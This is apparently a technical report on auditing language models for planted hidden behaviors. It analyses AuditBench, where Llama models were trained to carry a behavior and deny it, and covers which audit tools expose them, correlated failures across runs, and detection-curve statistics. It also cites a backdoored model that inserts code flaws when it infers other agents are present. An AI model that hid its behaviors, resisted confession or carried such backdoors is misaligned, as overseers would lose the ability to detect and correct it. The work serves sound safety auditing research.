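AuditBench has 56 target models because the researchers planted each of 14 behaviors in four ways. Every model starts as Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. Half of the models learned their behavior from 3,000 example conversations that display it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned it from 40,000 invented documents about an AI model that has it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess to its behavior. They used supervised finetuning for half of each group,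 on transcripts from which another model had edited out the confessions. They used KTO for the rest, which also shows the model the original confessions as examples of what to avoid.

The auditing agent is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It audited every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648 runs.

An error in the training data nearly invalidated half of the benchmark. It caused some of the first KTO models to continue past the end of their answers and write the user's next message. The researchers found this in 20.3% of the transcripts they sampled, corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. The results below come from the corrected models.

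### One average, very different behaviors

When the agent could investigate only through ordinary chat, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs, but its success rate varied by behavior and by model. It found the concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs and the deference to mistaken users in 17 of 64. On one model that opposes AI regulation, it succeeded in 1 of 16 runs. If every run on every model had a 35.5% chance of success, sixteen runs would all fail in fewer than one in a thousand audits.

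The first two behaviors show how strongly runs can fail together. Their average detection probability is 0.60, and the mixture model gives a pairwise correlation of 0.47. If an auditor faces one of the two without knowing which, a second run succeeds 79% of the time after a success and 32% of the time after a failure. Sheshadri and colleagues singled out these behaviors because tools affected them in opposite ways, so 0.47 isn't an estimate for all 14. A correlation of that size is still plausible, since Bay and Yearick calculated correlations between 0.41 and 0.61 for two language models on two sets of math problems.

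### What a different tool changes

The model that opposes AI regulation behaves normally until someone raises specific legislation, which the agent seldom did. The table shows the results when the agent had one more tool for auditing that model, which learned its behavior from documents and had the milder training against confession. The last column assumes that the observed rate is exact.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successes in 16 runs | Runs for a 95% chance |
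|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 47 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 8 | 5 |
| Activation oracle | 14 | 2 |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 15 | 2 |
| Scaffolded text completion | 15 | 2 |

A sparse autoencoder breaks the target model's internal activity into features that people can label, and here the labels included AI governance and regulation. An activation oracle is a language model that describes another model's internal activity in words. In prefilling, the auditor writes the opening words of the target's answer. In text completion, the target continues raw text with no chat format. "Scaffolded" means a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, runs them all, and returns the results to the agent.

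The figure of 47 runs is uncertain because it rests on one success in 16. A 95% confidence interval for that detection probability is 0.2% to 30%, so the true number of runs could be anywhere from 9 to about 1,900. Still, no reasonable reading of the data favors more repetition over a better tool on this model.

None of the tools that examine internal activity helped the agent with the model that gives Anthropic's researchers only praise. With scaffolded user sampling, which makes the target write the user's side of a conversation, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The target produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then tested how the target treated people from different AI companies.

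These runs did not all use the same amount of compute, because the agent's limit of 25,000 tokens per run excludes tool output, and a single scaffolded call can send the target 100 prompts. An auditor comparing tools on a fixed budget would have to count those prompts, which would narrow the gap between the scaffolded tools and ordinary chat.

Offering the agent a tool doesn't vary the audit if the agent ignores it. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it, so those runs were effectively default runs. Plain prefilling, user sampling and text completion had success rates of 34.5% to 35.0%, almost the same as chat alone, while their scaffolded versions had success rates of 51.6% to 58.0%.

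Even the scaffolded tools did little for the hardest targets. The average success rate across all tools fell from 51.3% on models that learned from documents and had the milder training against confession to 22.2% on models that learned from conversations and had KTO training. In the harder group, nine of the twelve added tools did worse than chat alone, and the best beat it by only 2.1 percentage points. Scaffolded text completion, the best tool overall, succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of document-trained models. Its overall rate of 58.0% implies about 31% on the models trained on conversations. Text completion may work so well on the document-trained models because it prompts them to reproduce the documents. It would probably help less on a model whose bad habit was not described in its training documents.

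### Two runs, alike or different

A tool with a low average success rate can still be worth using if it succeeds where the others fail. Petri is the clearest example. Sheshadri and colleagues ran Petri on every target in advance and let the agent read the 50 most suspicious transcripts. This lowered the agent's overall success rate from 35.5% to 30.9%, partly because the transcripts distracted it from leads it would otherwise have followed. But the agent found deference in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, while its successes on animal welfare fell from 60 to 37.

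Suppose an auditor has the budget for two runs and thinks the two behaviors are equally likely. The table gives the chance that at least one run succeeds if the runs are independent once the behavior is fixed.

| Two runs | Finds animal welfare | Finds deference | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both default | 99.6% | 46.1% | 72.8% |
| Both with Petri transcripts | 82.2% | 87.1% | 84.6% |
| One of each | 97.4% | 73.6% | 85.5% |

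A single run of either kind succeeds about 60% of the time on these two behaviors, so the differences between pairs come almost entirely from how their misses overlap. Two unrelated runs at that rate would succeed about 84% of the time. The default pair falls eleven points short of this because the first run nearly always finds animal welfare, so the second run adds little there. The mixed pair does about one point better than unrelated runs, which is a small real example of the negative covariance that Littlewood and Miller described.

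The mixed pair and the Petri pair are too close to rank. They differ by 0.8 points, and the standard error of that difference is about 2.7 points even if all 64 runs of each kind count as independent. Which pair comes out ahead also depends on the equal prior. If the auditor thinks the chance of the animal-welfare behavior is below 47%, two Petri runs are better.

The table makes two assumptions that may not hold in real audits. One is that the agent succeeds equally often on all four target models, because each count combines their results. In the extreme case, 16 of the 17 successes on deference came from one model and the last from a second. Two default runs would then find deference 28% of the time instead of 46%. Combining the models can only overstate how often two runs of the same type find a behavior, but it can overstate or understate the rate for two runs of different types.

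The other assumption concerns the transcripts. All the Petri runs on a given model read the same stored set, so the figure of 41 in 64 depends on just four sets. If a set contains no sign of the behavior, both runs of a Petri pair can fail. The mixed pair has some protection against this because one of its runs is a default run.

Each set of Petri transcripts took about 318 conversations of up to 15 turns with the target. Four default runs would find these two behaviors 85.5% of the time, exactly as often as the mixed pair. The auditor could therefore get the same result with two more default runs, which would almost certainly use less of the budget than 318 conversations. Petri's transcripts are worth using only when the auditor already has them, or when default runs would keep missing the behavior however many there were.

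### Do different language models miss the same things?

Every AuditBench run used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the auditing model, so the benchmark has no data on what would happen with a model from another company. The best evidence on that comes from exams.

When two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this on two public leaderboards. Among 71 models on the first, pairs agreed on 60% of the questions that both got wrong, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on the second, the figures were 42% and 13%. After allowing for accuracy and other features, models from the same company agreed more, but only by 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. More accurate models also agreed more, even when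 they came from different companies and had different designs.

Models from different companies may even be the same model. On the first leaderboard, a Google model and one from the startup Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

Raw agreement can mislead, because two accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right. If each is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both are right on 81% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for this with a score of the form

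(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is that of two unrelated models with the same accuracies. The score is 0 for unrelated models and 1 for models that always agree. It rose with capability, which is bad news for an auditor who wants the best available models and also wants them to fail separately.

Neither measure directly shows how often a whole search fails, which happens when every run misses, whether or not the runs make the same wrong guess. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports how often all the models in a group failed together. All 67 models tested, from 21 providers, failed on 17 of 330 competition math problems. That is 5.2%, whereas a standard statistical model fitted to how pairs of models fail together predicted 2.3%. In a smaller pool of 15 models, errors were only slightly less correlated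 between models from different companies than between models from the same company. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.46 across companies and 0.53 within a company on one set of questions, and 0.38 and 0.40 on another.

Multiple-choice tests probably understate how often auditing searches fail together, because a model can guess the right option, while an auditing agent has no list of answers to choose from. In Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, with three possible answers. At least one model was right on 949 of 1,000 items, which is less than the 97% expected from nine people guessing at random. When Chen posed graduate science questions without answer options, all the models failed together on 12.7% of them.

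In Kohli's experiment, all nine models were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Kohli also had labels from 100 people for each item. Grouping the items by how much those people disagreed, as a measure of difficulty, explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voters, so the models evidently share weaknesses that people don't. This is a reason to keep some of the budget for a human investigator, even one who is slower and less thorough than an agent.

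The correlation between models depends heavily on the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading companies' models on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. On the 62 tasks in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the weaker models had an average correlation of 0.90, but the two best, a Claude and a Gemini, had a correlation of only 0.12. Because these values vary so widely, an auditor can't use a correlation from an exam in a model of an audit.

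*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes an experiment that comes closer to auditing. Five models each looked for known flaws in a benchmark for AI agents. Together they found 20 of 24 (83%), while the best single model found 13 (54%), and each model found something the others had missed. The experiment didn't compare this with five runs of the best model. If that model's runs were independent and each had a 54% chance of finding any given flaw, five runs would find 98% of the flaws. If every run found the same 13, five runs would still find only 54%. How much the other four models add depends on where the real figure falls in that range.

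### When the first ideas are all alike

Unlike a model answering a set exam question, an auditing agent has to decide what to ask, so runs can also fail together because they start with the same ideas.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied 25 models in detail, collecting 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests. They represented the meaning of each answer as a list of numbers and measured how similar these lists were, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. In the best-known example, most of the models' metaphors about time compared it to a river.

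*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda et al., 2026) argues that answers to the same request will always look similar on this scale. Between 20% and 32% of pairs that expressed different ideas also scored above 0.8. The original pairs did so two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains after accounting for this baseline.

In Schaeffer and colleagues' data, 80.5% of 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models used a river, and the rest were spread across many rarer comparisons. Many of these came from 132 answers that gave several metaphors instead of one, and 26 of the 37 comparisons in the data appeared only in such answers. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changes to the prompt reliably made answers more varied. To make runs less alike, an auditor could ask a model once for a long list of possible hidden behaviors and assign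 each run a different item. That should cover more possibilities than asking fifty runs to think of one idea each, although nobody has tested it on planted behaviors.

Variety of this kind doesn't guarantee independent failures. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models in two ways, including how much their answers differed in meaning, and then checked which pairs made the same mistakes on ten other benchmarks. The pairs whose answers differed most in meaning shared as many errors beyond chance as the pairs whose answers differed least.

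Tieman and Markou's second measure compares models' answers using file compression. If two texts have patterns in common, a compression program can store them together in less space than it needs for them separately. The measure excludes similarity due only to which characters each model uses. Excess shared error was 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the most different, so even the most different pairs failed together more often than chance. An auditor could use the method to shortlist models with little effort, but it predicts shared errors only weakly. After controlling for capability and meaning, the rank correlation between difference and excess shared error was only −0.22.

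### Four hundred attempts on one target

An auditor could judge variety by reading transcripts if runs that look different also tended to succeed on different occasions. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026) provides a rough test of this. Four models each made 100 attempts to break into the same deliberately insecure server, which had three weak services. Erdem recorded the order of attack stages in each run and counted the distinct sequences. The table shows results for the three models run at the same randomness setting.

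| Model | Distinct sequences in 100 runs | Runs that broke into all three services | Most common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 98 | 56 | Ran out of turns (23 runs) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 69 | 25 | Declared the job finished too early (52) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48 | 85 | Gave up within three turns (8) |

GPT-4o-mini almost never repeated a sequence across runs, yet it succeeded far less often than Gemini, which repeated sequences about half of the time. GPT-4o-mini's 56 successful runs all followed different sequences, as did nearly all its failed runs. Three models are too few to establish a relationship, and longer runs have more room to diverge. Still, the result suggests that distinct strategies shouldn't be counted as independent chances of success.

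Using one run of each model is no better on average than using two Gemini runs, even though the failures in the last column are specific to particular models. GPT-4o-mini got into the file server in 98 runs and Gemini in 85, but Gemini's advantage on the other two services outweighs this. If an auditor cared about one of the three weaknesses, chosen at random, and runs were independent, two Gemini runs would find it 98.8% of the time and one run of each model would find it 98.6% of the time.

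Anthropic's servers were overloaded for part of the experiment, and the resulting errors cut short 39 of the 100 runs by the fourth model, Claude Sonnet 4. Its success rate on one service fell from 84% in the first 50 runs to 54% in the last 50. An early draft of the study had counted these errors as refusals by the model. An outage like this affects a whole batch of runs, and an auditor can limit the damage by retrying failed calls, spreading runs over several days and checking the logs before counting a run as a miss.

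### Which variation is worth buying?

The strongest evidence favors changing what the target model receives. Scaffolded tools forced this change by sending the target inputs that the agent would not have written, and they found behaviors that the default agent almost never found. An optional tool is a weaker change because the agent can ignore it and keep chatting as before. An auditor who adds a configuration should therefore check the transcripts to confirm that its runs did something different.

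Changing the auditing model comes next, as Nogueira and colleagues' experiment suggested, but the exam results indicate that using a model from a different supplier removes only some of the shared error. A second model of similar ability is probably worth a share of the runs if it costs about the same, but a much weaker one isn't, as the Gemini example shows. Rewording the instructions or increasing the randomness has the least support, unless the new wording directs each run to a different topic or hypothesis.

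An auditor can test a pair of configurations, A and B, on planted behaviors before relying on it. The auditor runs each configuration n times on every behavior and counts the misses, k_A and k_B. The estimated probability that one run of A and one run of B both miss a behavior is k_A k_B / n². For two runs of A, the estimate is k_A(k_A − 1) / (n(n − 1)), which avoids pairing a run with itself. The auditor then averages each estimate over the behaviors and compares plans of equal cost. If B costs three times as much as A, the fair comparison is between one run of each and four runs of A.

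## What detection curve should an auditor expect as the budget grows?

Suppose ten runs of an auditing agent find half of the planted behaviors in a test set. A hundred runs might find nearly all of them, or hardly any more than the first ten did, depending on how detection probabilities vary among behaviors.

### Three shapes

The detection curve approaches certainty exponentially if every behavior has the same detection probability, and much more slowly, as a power law, if the probabilities follow a Beta distribution. If some share of the behaviors can't be detected at any budget, the curve levels off below certainty.

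The table gives the chance of detection in each case when single runs succeed 10% of the time on average. The pairwise correlation is 0.1 in the Beta and plateau columns and zero in the exponential one.

| Runs | Exponential | Beta (power law) | Unreachable share (plateau) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 52% | 46% |
| 20 | 88% | 67% | 52% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 90% | 53% |
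| 200 | nearly 100% | 95% | 53% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 99% | 53% |

On the exponential curve, doubling the budget squares the chance of a miss, so 0.35 after ten runs becomes 0.12 after twenty. On the power-law curve, doubling the budget eventually multiplies the chance of a miss by about 2^(−a), where a is the first parameter of the Beta distribution. With a = 0.9, each doubling cuts the chance of a miss by a little under half, whether the auditor goes from 100 runs to 200 or from 1,000 to 2,000. On the curve that plateaus, doubling the budget after twenty runs raises the chance of detection by less than one percentage point.

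The three curves are easy to confuse at small budgets. A 50% chance of detection takes 7 runs on the exponential curve, 10 on the Beta curve and 15 on the curve with a plateau. A 95% chance takes 29 runs on the exponential curve and 217 on the Beta curve, and the curve with a plateau never reaches it.

### Why very hard behaviors slow the curve

For small p, the density of the Beta distribution is proportional to p^(a−1), so the share of behaviors with a detection probability below some small value x is proportional to x^a. After n runs, the agent has found nearly all the behaviors with p far above 1/n and almost none of those with p far below it. The misses are therefore roughly the behaviors with p below 1/n, and their share is proportional to n^(−a). The exact calculation gives

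E[(1 − p)^n] = Γ(a + b) Γ(b + n) / [Γ(b) Γ(a + b + n)], which approaches [Γ(a + b)/Γ(b)] n^(−a)

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to numbers that aren't whole.

For the Beta distribution in the table, the approximation is 6.5 × n^(−0.9). It gives the correct miss rate of 1.3% at 1,000 runs, but at ten runs it gives 82% when the true rate is 48%. The power law describes only the later part of the curve, so an auditor can't read the exponent directly off a pilot of ten runs.

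A larger budget helps less when a is smaller. If a is 0.9, the share of behaviors with p below 0.1% is about an eighth of the share with p below 1%. If a is 0.3, it is half, so an auditor who multiplies the budget by ten still misses half of what the smaller budget missed.

If p averages 0.1 and the pairwise correlation is 0.25, a is 0.3. Detection is 39% after 10 runs, 68% after 100 and 84% after 1,000. Reaching 95% takes about 51,000 runs instead of 217, even though every behavior is reachable and single runs succeed just as often.

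### Evidence from math problems

The best data on long detection curves come from language models that attempted the same problems thousands of times. Researchers noticed that the average success rate in such experiments followed a power law in the number of attempts. This was puzzling, because repeated attempts at any one problem should give an exponential curve.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) resolved the puzzle using records of seven small models from the Pythia family. Each model had made 10,000 independent attempts at each of 128 competition math problems. On every problem, the chance that all attempts failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts. The average over problems followed a power law because a few problems had such low success probabilities that they stayed unsolved long after the others.

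Schaeffer and colleagues also proved that the average follows a power law with exponent a if the density of success probabilities near zero is proportional to p^(a−1), and that under mild conditions only such a density produces that power law. The distribution only has to behave like a Beta distribution near zero. Strictly, the law applies to −ln D(n), which is almost equal to the chance of a miss once misses are rare.

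The exponents ranged from 0.19 for the smallest model to 0.37 for the largest, so the success rate rises very slowly with more attempts. The fitted curve for the largest model gives a success rate of 47% after 100 attempts, 73% after 1,000 and 87% after 10,000. If the curve continued, reaching 95% would take about 140,000 attempts.

Some sets of tasks have no slow tail. Schaeffer and colleagues analyzed another experiment, in which researchers repeatedly varied harmful requests until a model complied. Llama 3 8B eventually complied with every request, and its curve rose faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that power laws are common in published results partly because benchmark makers deliberately include problems of widely varying difficulty. Planted behaviors may follow a power law for the same reason. If a team chooses some behaviors because they are hard to find,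 the exponent it measures partly reflects that choice, and behaviors that arise by accident may have a different one.

Figures from Bay and Yearick allow a rough test of the Beta distribution. Llama 3 8B succeeded in 27% of its attempts at a set of math problems, with a pairwise correlation of 0.48. A Beta distribution with that average and correlation predicts that 10,000 attempts will solve about 94% of the problems, and they actually solved 98%. The ends of the correlation's 95% confidence interval, 0.41 and 0.55, give predictions of 97% and 90%. So the Beta distribution somewhat underestimated success here, and modest uncertainty about the correlation changed the predicted number of unsolved problems fourfold.

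### Predicting the curve from a small sample

Few auditors have the budget for thousands of runs on each behavior. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) examines how to use a sample averaging 1 to 100 attempts per problem to predict the share of problems a model will solve in 10 to 1,000 attempts.

The usual method is to plot the results on logarithmic axes and extend a straight line through them. Kazdan and colleagues object that the points all come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and that some are much noisier than others. The early trend may also not continue. Suppose the true miss rate after n runs is 0.9/n + 0.1/n^0.2. The first term is larger when n is small, and the second is larger when n is large. A line through the values at 1 and 10 runs predicts a miss rate of 0.4% at 1,000 runs, but the true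 rate is 2.6%. In tests on real data, straight-line fits often predicted success rates above 100%.

Kazdan and colleagues instead fit a Beta distribution to the raw counts. If the agent found behavior i in s_i of n_i runs, the probability of that result under the Beta distribution is

C(n_i, s_i) × B(s_i + a, n_i − s_i + b) / B(a, b)

Here C(n_i, s_i) is the number of ways to choose which runs succeed, and B(x, y) = Γ(x)Γ(y)/Γ(x + y). The auditor multiplies these probabilities over all the behaviors, finds the a and b that maximize the product, and uses them to calculate D(n) for any n. A behavior with no successes counts as evidence of a low p without forcing the estimate to zero.

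This method, called a beta-binomial fit, also works when some behaviors have had more runs than others, so the auditor can concentrate on the hard ones. Knowing whether p is 0.25 or 0.75 doesn't help predict the result of 100 runs, since the agent will find the behavior either way. Kazdan and colleagues show that, for a simpler estimator and with known probabilities, the best number of attempts at a problem is proportional to the square root of p(1 − p)^(2n−1). This is largest at p = 1/(2n), or 0.5% when predicting n = 100 runs. Since nobody knows the probabilities in advance, their practical rule is to make the next attempt on the problem with the fewest successes, breaking ties in favor of the one with the fewest attempts.

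They checked the predictions against 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems in programming, mathematics and harmful requests. Their predictions were the most accurate across the models and datasets they tried. They couldn't isolate how much of the improvement on real data came from concentrating on hard problems, but in simulations this helped most when a few very hard problems were mixed with many easy ones.

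The rule assumes that every problem is solvable, which is a weakness in audits. If the agent can't find one of the planted behaviors, the rule assigns every remaining run to that behavior once the agent has found all the others. An auditor should therefore set a maximum number of runs per behavior.

### Setting aside what the agent has already found

Concentrating on unsolved problems can also save money when the goal is to solve as many as possible. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this called reset-and-discard. The model attempts each problem in a pool once, discards the ones it has solved, and repeats with the rest until the budget runs out.

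They compare this with working on one problem until it is solved and then moving to the next. Under a power law with an exponent a below 1, the expected number of attempts needed to solve a randomly chosen problem is infinite, because the rare, very hard problems take so many attempts. The number of problems solved in t attempts grows in proportion to t^a, compared with t for reset-and-discard with a large enough pool.

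Meir and colleagues prove that moving on after every failed attempt is the best strategy for any distribution of difficulty, as long as attempts are independent and the solver can't tell in advance which problems are hard. This is because, as with Blackwell's rule for searching boxes, each failure lowers the estimated chance that the next attempt at the same problem will succeed.

On a set of grade-school math problems, trying each problem once solved 81% of them, while spending the same number of attempts on one problem at a time solved 34%. Spreading attempts across problems also worked when each attempt was a full run of a coding agent trying to fix a real software bug. It took between 1/36 and 1/17 as many attempts to fix the same number of bugs.

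An auditor who would never spend the whole budget on one target will save less than this. Suppose a developer has many models, each with one hidden behavior, and the detection probabilities follow the Beta distribution in the table. Giving every model 100 runs would find 90% of the behaviors. Reset-and-discard also finds 90%, but with an average of 24 runs per model, because most models leave the pool early.

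The method needs a pool of separate targets. It suits a developer auditing many versions of a model, an auditor who has a list of specific suspicions about one model and can confirm each separately, or a pilot on planted behaviors. Until the agent has found every behavior once, the method chooses runs in the same order as the rule of Kazdan and colleagues. It doesn't help an auditor looking for a single unknown behavior in a single model, because the first success ends the search.

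The auditor must also be able to recognize a success. Meir and colleagues prove that the advantage holds with an imperfect checker if its false-negative and false-positive rates add up to less than 1, as they do for any checker better than guessing. But if the auditor accepts a false report, the model leaves the pool with its real behavior still hidden.

Models with no hidden behavior never leave the pool, so they make up a growing share of it. If half of the models are clean and the agent has a 0.1 chance per run of finding the behavior in each of the others, 89% of the models left after twenty rounds are clean. The developer needs a rule for stopping, even though some of the remaining models still have hidden behaviors.

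An auditor can also estimate the exponent from the rounds. Under a Beta distribution, the number of problems left after n rounds, divided by the number solved in the next round, is (a + b + n)/a on average. This ratio grows linearly with n, with slope 1/a. For a small Llama model on 164 programming problems, the first 15 rounds gave an exponent of 0.34, the same value that Meir and colleagues obtained from 100 attempts at every problem.

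### Forecasting rare behavior after release

A developer who suspects a behavior may want to know whether it will appear among millions of user queries, but testing a few hundred may produce no examples. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) predicts the risk at larger scale by measuring how close the tested queries came to producing the behavior.

Their basic measure is the elicitation probability, the chance that a given query produces the behavior each time the model answers it. A query may get only safe answers in a small test and still have an elicitation probability of one in a million. The largest elicitation probability in a set of queries grows with the number of queries. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds, Jones and colleagues found that −log Q(n) falls roughly as a power law in n.

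Suppose the one-in-100 query has an elicitation probability of 10^(−6) and the one-in-1,000 query has 10^(−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, the one-in-10,000 query will have a probability of about 0.2% and the one-in-100,000 query about 1.7%. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten largest probabilities in the test set and justify its form with extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima.

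They tested the method by trying to get Claude models to produce instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. Using 900 queries to forecast the largest elicitation probability among 90,000, the method came within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of forecasts. Over a wider range of test sizes, that share was 72%. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the largest ones. On multiple-choice questions about seeking power and avoiding shutdown, the method's average error was 5 percentage points.

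They then used the forecasts to choose between two ways of spending the same budget. An automated tester could write its queries with a cheap model or with one that cost 10 to 100 times as much per query, and the forecasts predicted which would find the most effective query. They were right in 63% of 223 settings, while always choosing the more frequent winner would have been right in 54%. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time, so they were most reliable when a wrong choice would matter most.

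The method assumes that test queries and users' queries come from the same distribution, which is doubtful if users adapt to the model or put it to new uses. The method's results also depend heavily on which ten queries happen to score highest, and Jones and colleagues give no uncertainty ranges. They tested the method on at most 1,000 times as many queries as the sample contained, while a popular model receives billions a day.

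Estimating small probabilities by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, and several later papers try to reduce the amount needed. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) combines a more efficient estimator with forecasts based on extreme value theory. It used 30% of 7,725 queries to forecast the risk in the other 70%. The queries were 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, and they were split at random, so most requests probably appeared in both parts. That makes the test easier than forecasting the risk for untested requests.

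These forecasts can't replace an auditing agent, because someone has to define the behavior before measuring how often queries produce it. An agent can search for bad behavior, but its search doesn't measure that frequency. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) observes that methods that search for extreme failures reveal how a model fails but not how likely it is to fail in ordinary use. An auditor could use an agent to find the behavior and then a forecast to estimate how often users will encounter it.

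### What auditors have measured so far

Nobody appears to have published a detection curve covering hundreds of auditing runs on many planted behaviors. Sheshadri and colleagues have enough data to measure a curve up to 16 runs, but they report average success rates instead. Anthropic's experiment with pooled runs gives only two points on a curve for one game, and the number of runs at the second point is unclear.

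*Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) reports a small test of an auditor on a model that inserts security flaws into code when it infers that it is working with other AI agents. The auditor identified this trigger in 9 of 10 runs, and never named it in 10 runs on a clean model. If the true rate is 0.9 and the runs are independent, two runs have a 99% chance of finding the trigger at least once. But in each run the auditor received 36 outputs that already included examples with and without other agents, so it only had to recognize the pattern and did not have to search for it. The test also covers only one behavior, so it provides no information about how p varies across behaviors.

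Success rates on AuditBench vary too much among behaviors for the exponential curve to hold, but the existing results aren't enough to choose between a power law and a plateau or estimate an exponent. The exponents from math problems may not apply to audits, since attempts at math problems are much shorter and a program can check the answers.

### Running a pilot

An auditor who needs a curve will therefore have to measure one. A reasonable procedure has five steps:

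1. Collect as many different planted behaviors as possible, and choose the agent, tools and depth that the real audit will use. Changing any of them changes the curve.
2. Run the agent once on every behavior, then give further runs to the behaviors with the fewest successes, up to a fixed maximum such as 100 runs each.
3. Fit a Beta distribution to the counts, and then fit a second model that adds an unreachable share u. In the second model, the likelihood of every result is 1 − u times its Beta value, plus u if the agent never found the behavior.
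4. Predict detection at the planned budget with both models. To get an interval, draw a new set of behaviors at random from the pilot, allowing repeats, and refit both models. Do this about 1,000 times and keep the middle 95% of each model's predictions.
5. Test the method by fitting it to the first few runs on each behavior and predicting the rest.

In the fourth step, the auditor should draw whole behaviors rather than single runs or models, because models that share a behavior may be hard for the same reason. AuditBench has 56 target models but only 14 behaviors, which is a small sample. If a tenth of all behaviors were unreachable, a random set of 14 would contain none of them 23% of the time, and the pilot would then show no sign of a plateau.

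The number of behaviors that the agent finds exactly once is especially useful for predicting whether more runs will help. Suppose the agent makes 16 runs on each of 56 unrelated behaviors. Under the Beta distribution in the table, it should find about 13 of them exactly once. Under the distribution with a plateau, it should find only about 4 exactly once, because it usually finds a behavior either repeatedly or never. Many single successes therefore suggest that more runs will find behaviors the agent has missed so far. The test is less decisive if some behaviors are impossible for the agent to find and the rest vary widely in difficulty.

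No finite number of runs can distinguish an unreachable behavior from a very hard one, so the two models' predictions may differ widely beyond the pilot. Suppose the agent makes 100 pilot runs on each of 56 behaviors and finds 30 of them. If the other 26 are unreachable, 1,000 runs on each behavior will still find only 54%. But if each of the 26 has a detection probability of 0.001 per run, 1,000 runs on each would find 83%. The pilot doesn't rule this out at the usual 5% level, because there is a 7% chance that all 2,600 runs on those 26 behaviors would fail.

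The auditor can report the 54% as a measurement for 100 runs, but can justify only a wide range for 1,000 runs. Assuming a Beta distribution would narrow that range, but only because the distribution excludes unreachable behaviors.

Extending the pilot to 1,000 runs on each of the 26 missed behaviors would take another 23,400 runs and still leave doubt about detection probabilities of 0.0001. Before doing that, the auditor should read some of the failed transcripts and try a different tool on the missed behaviors, because scaffolded tools exposed AuditBench behaviors that the default agent almost never found.

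## How should reports from many runs be shared, pooled and checked?

On a detection curve, an audit counts as a success if at least one run is right. This works for planted behaviors because the researchers know the answer and can spot the correct report. In a real audit, someone has to pick out the correct report from the wrong ones without already knowing the answer.

### Finding a behavior and picking the right report

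Researchers who study repeated sampling distinguish coverage, the chance that at least one attempt is right, from selection, the choice of which attempt to believe. The difference appears even within a single AuditBench run, which can end with ten candidate behaviors and succeeds if any is correct. If every default run submits ten candidates, and each of the 35.5% of runs that succeed includes exactly one correct candidate, only 3.6% of all candidates are correct.

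The simplest way to select among runs is to take their most common answer. Bay and Yearick tested this using the small model that attempted each of 500 math problems 256 times. At least one attempt was right on 88% of the problems, but the most common answer was right on only 45%, and that figure hardly changed after 64 attempts. More attempts make the vote more likely to settle on the answer the model tends to give most often, even if that answer is wrong.

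The same thing can happen in an audit. Suppose each run has a 0.1 chance of identifying the behavior, a 0.3 chance of mistaking it for sycophancy, as the agents did with the increasingly peppy model, and a 0.6 chance of reporting nothing. Going from 10 runs to 30 raises the chance that at least one run is right from 65% to 96%, but lowers the chance that the correct report gets the most votes from 9% to 2%.

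Voting does better when the wrong answers are scattered. In Bay and Yearick's data, more than half of the vote's successes came from problems the model usually got wrong, because its errors were all different and the correct answer was still the most common. But errors often aren't scattered. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions, and those that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

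An auditor should therefore pool reports into one list of claims, merging duplicates and keeping claims that came from only one run. The number of runs that produced a claim can help the auditor decide what to read first, but a low number is a poor reason to discard a claim.

### How false reports accumulate

Keeping every claim also keeps false reports of behaviors that the target model doesn't have. If each run on a clean model produces a false report 2% of the time, 100 independent runs produce at least one with probability 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%. A developer who delayed a release whenever any run reported a problem would delay 87% of its clean models.

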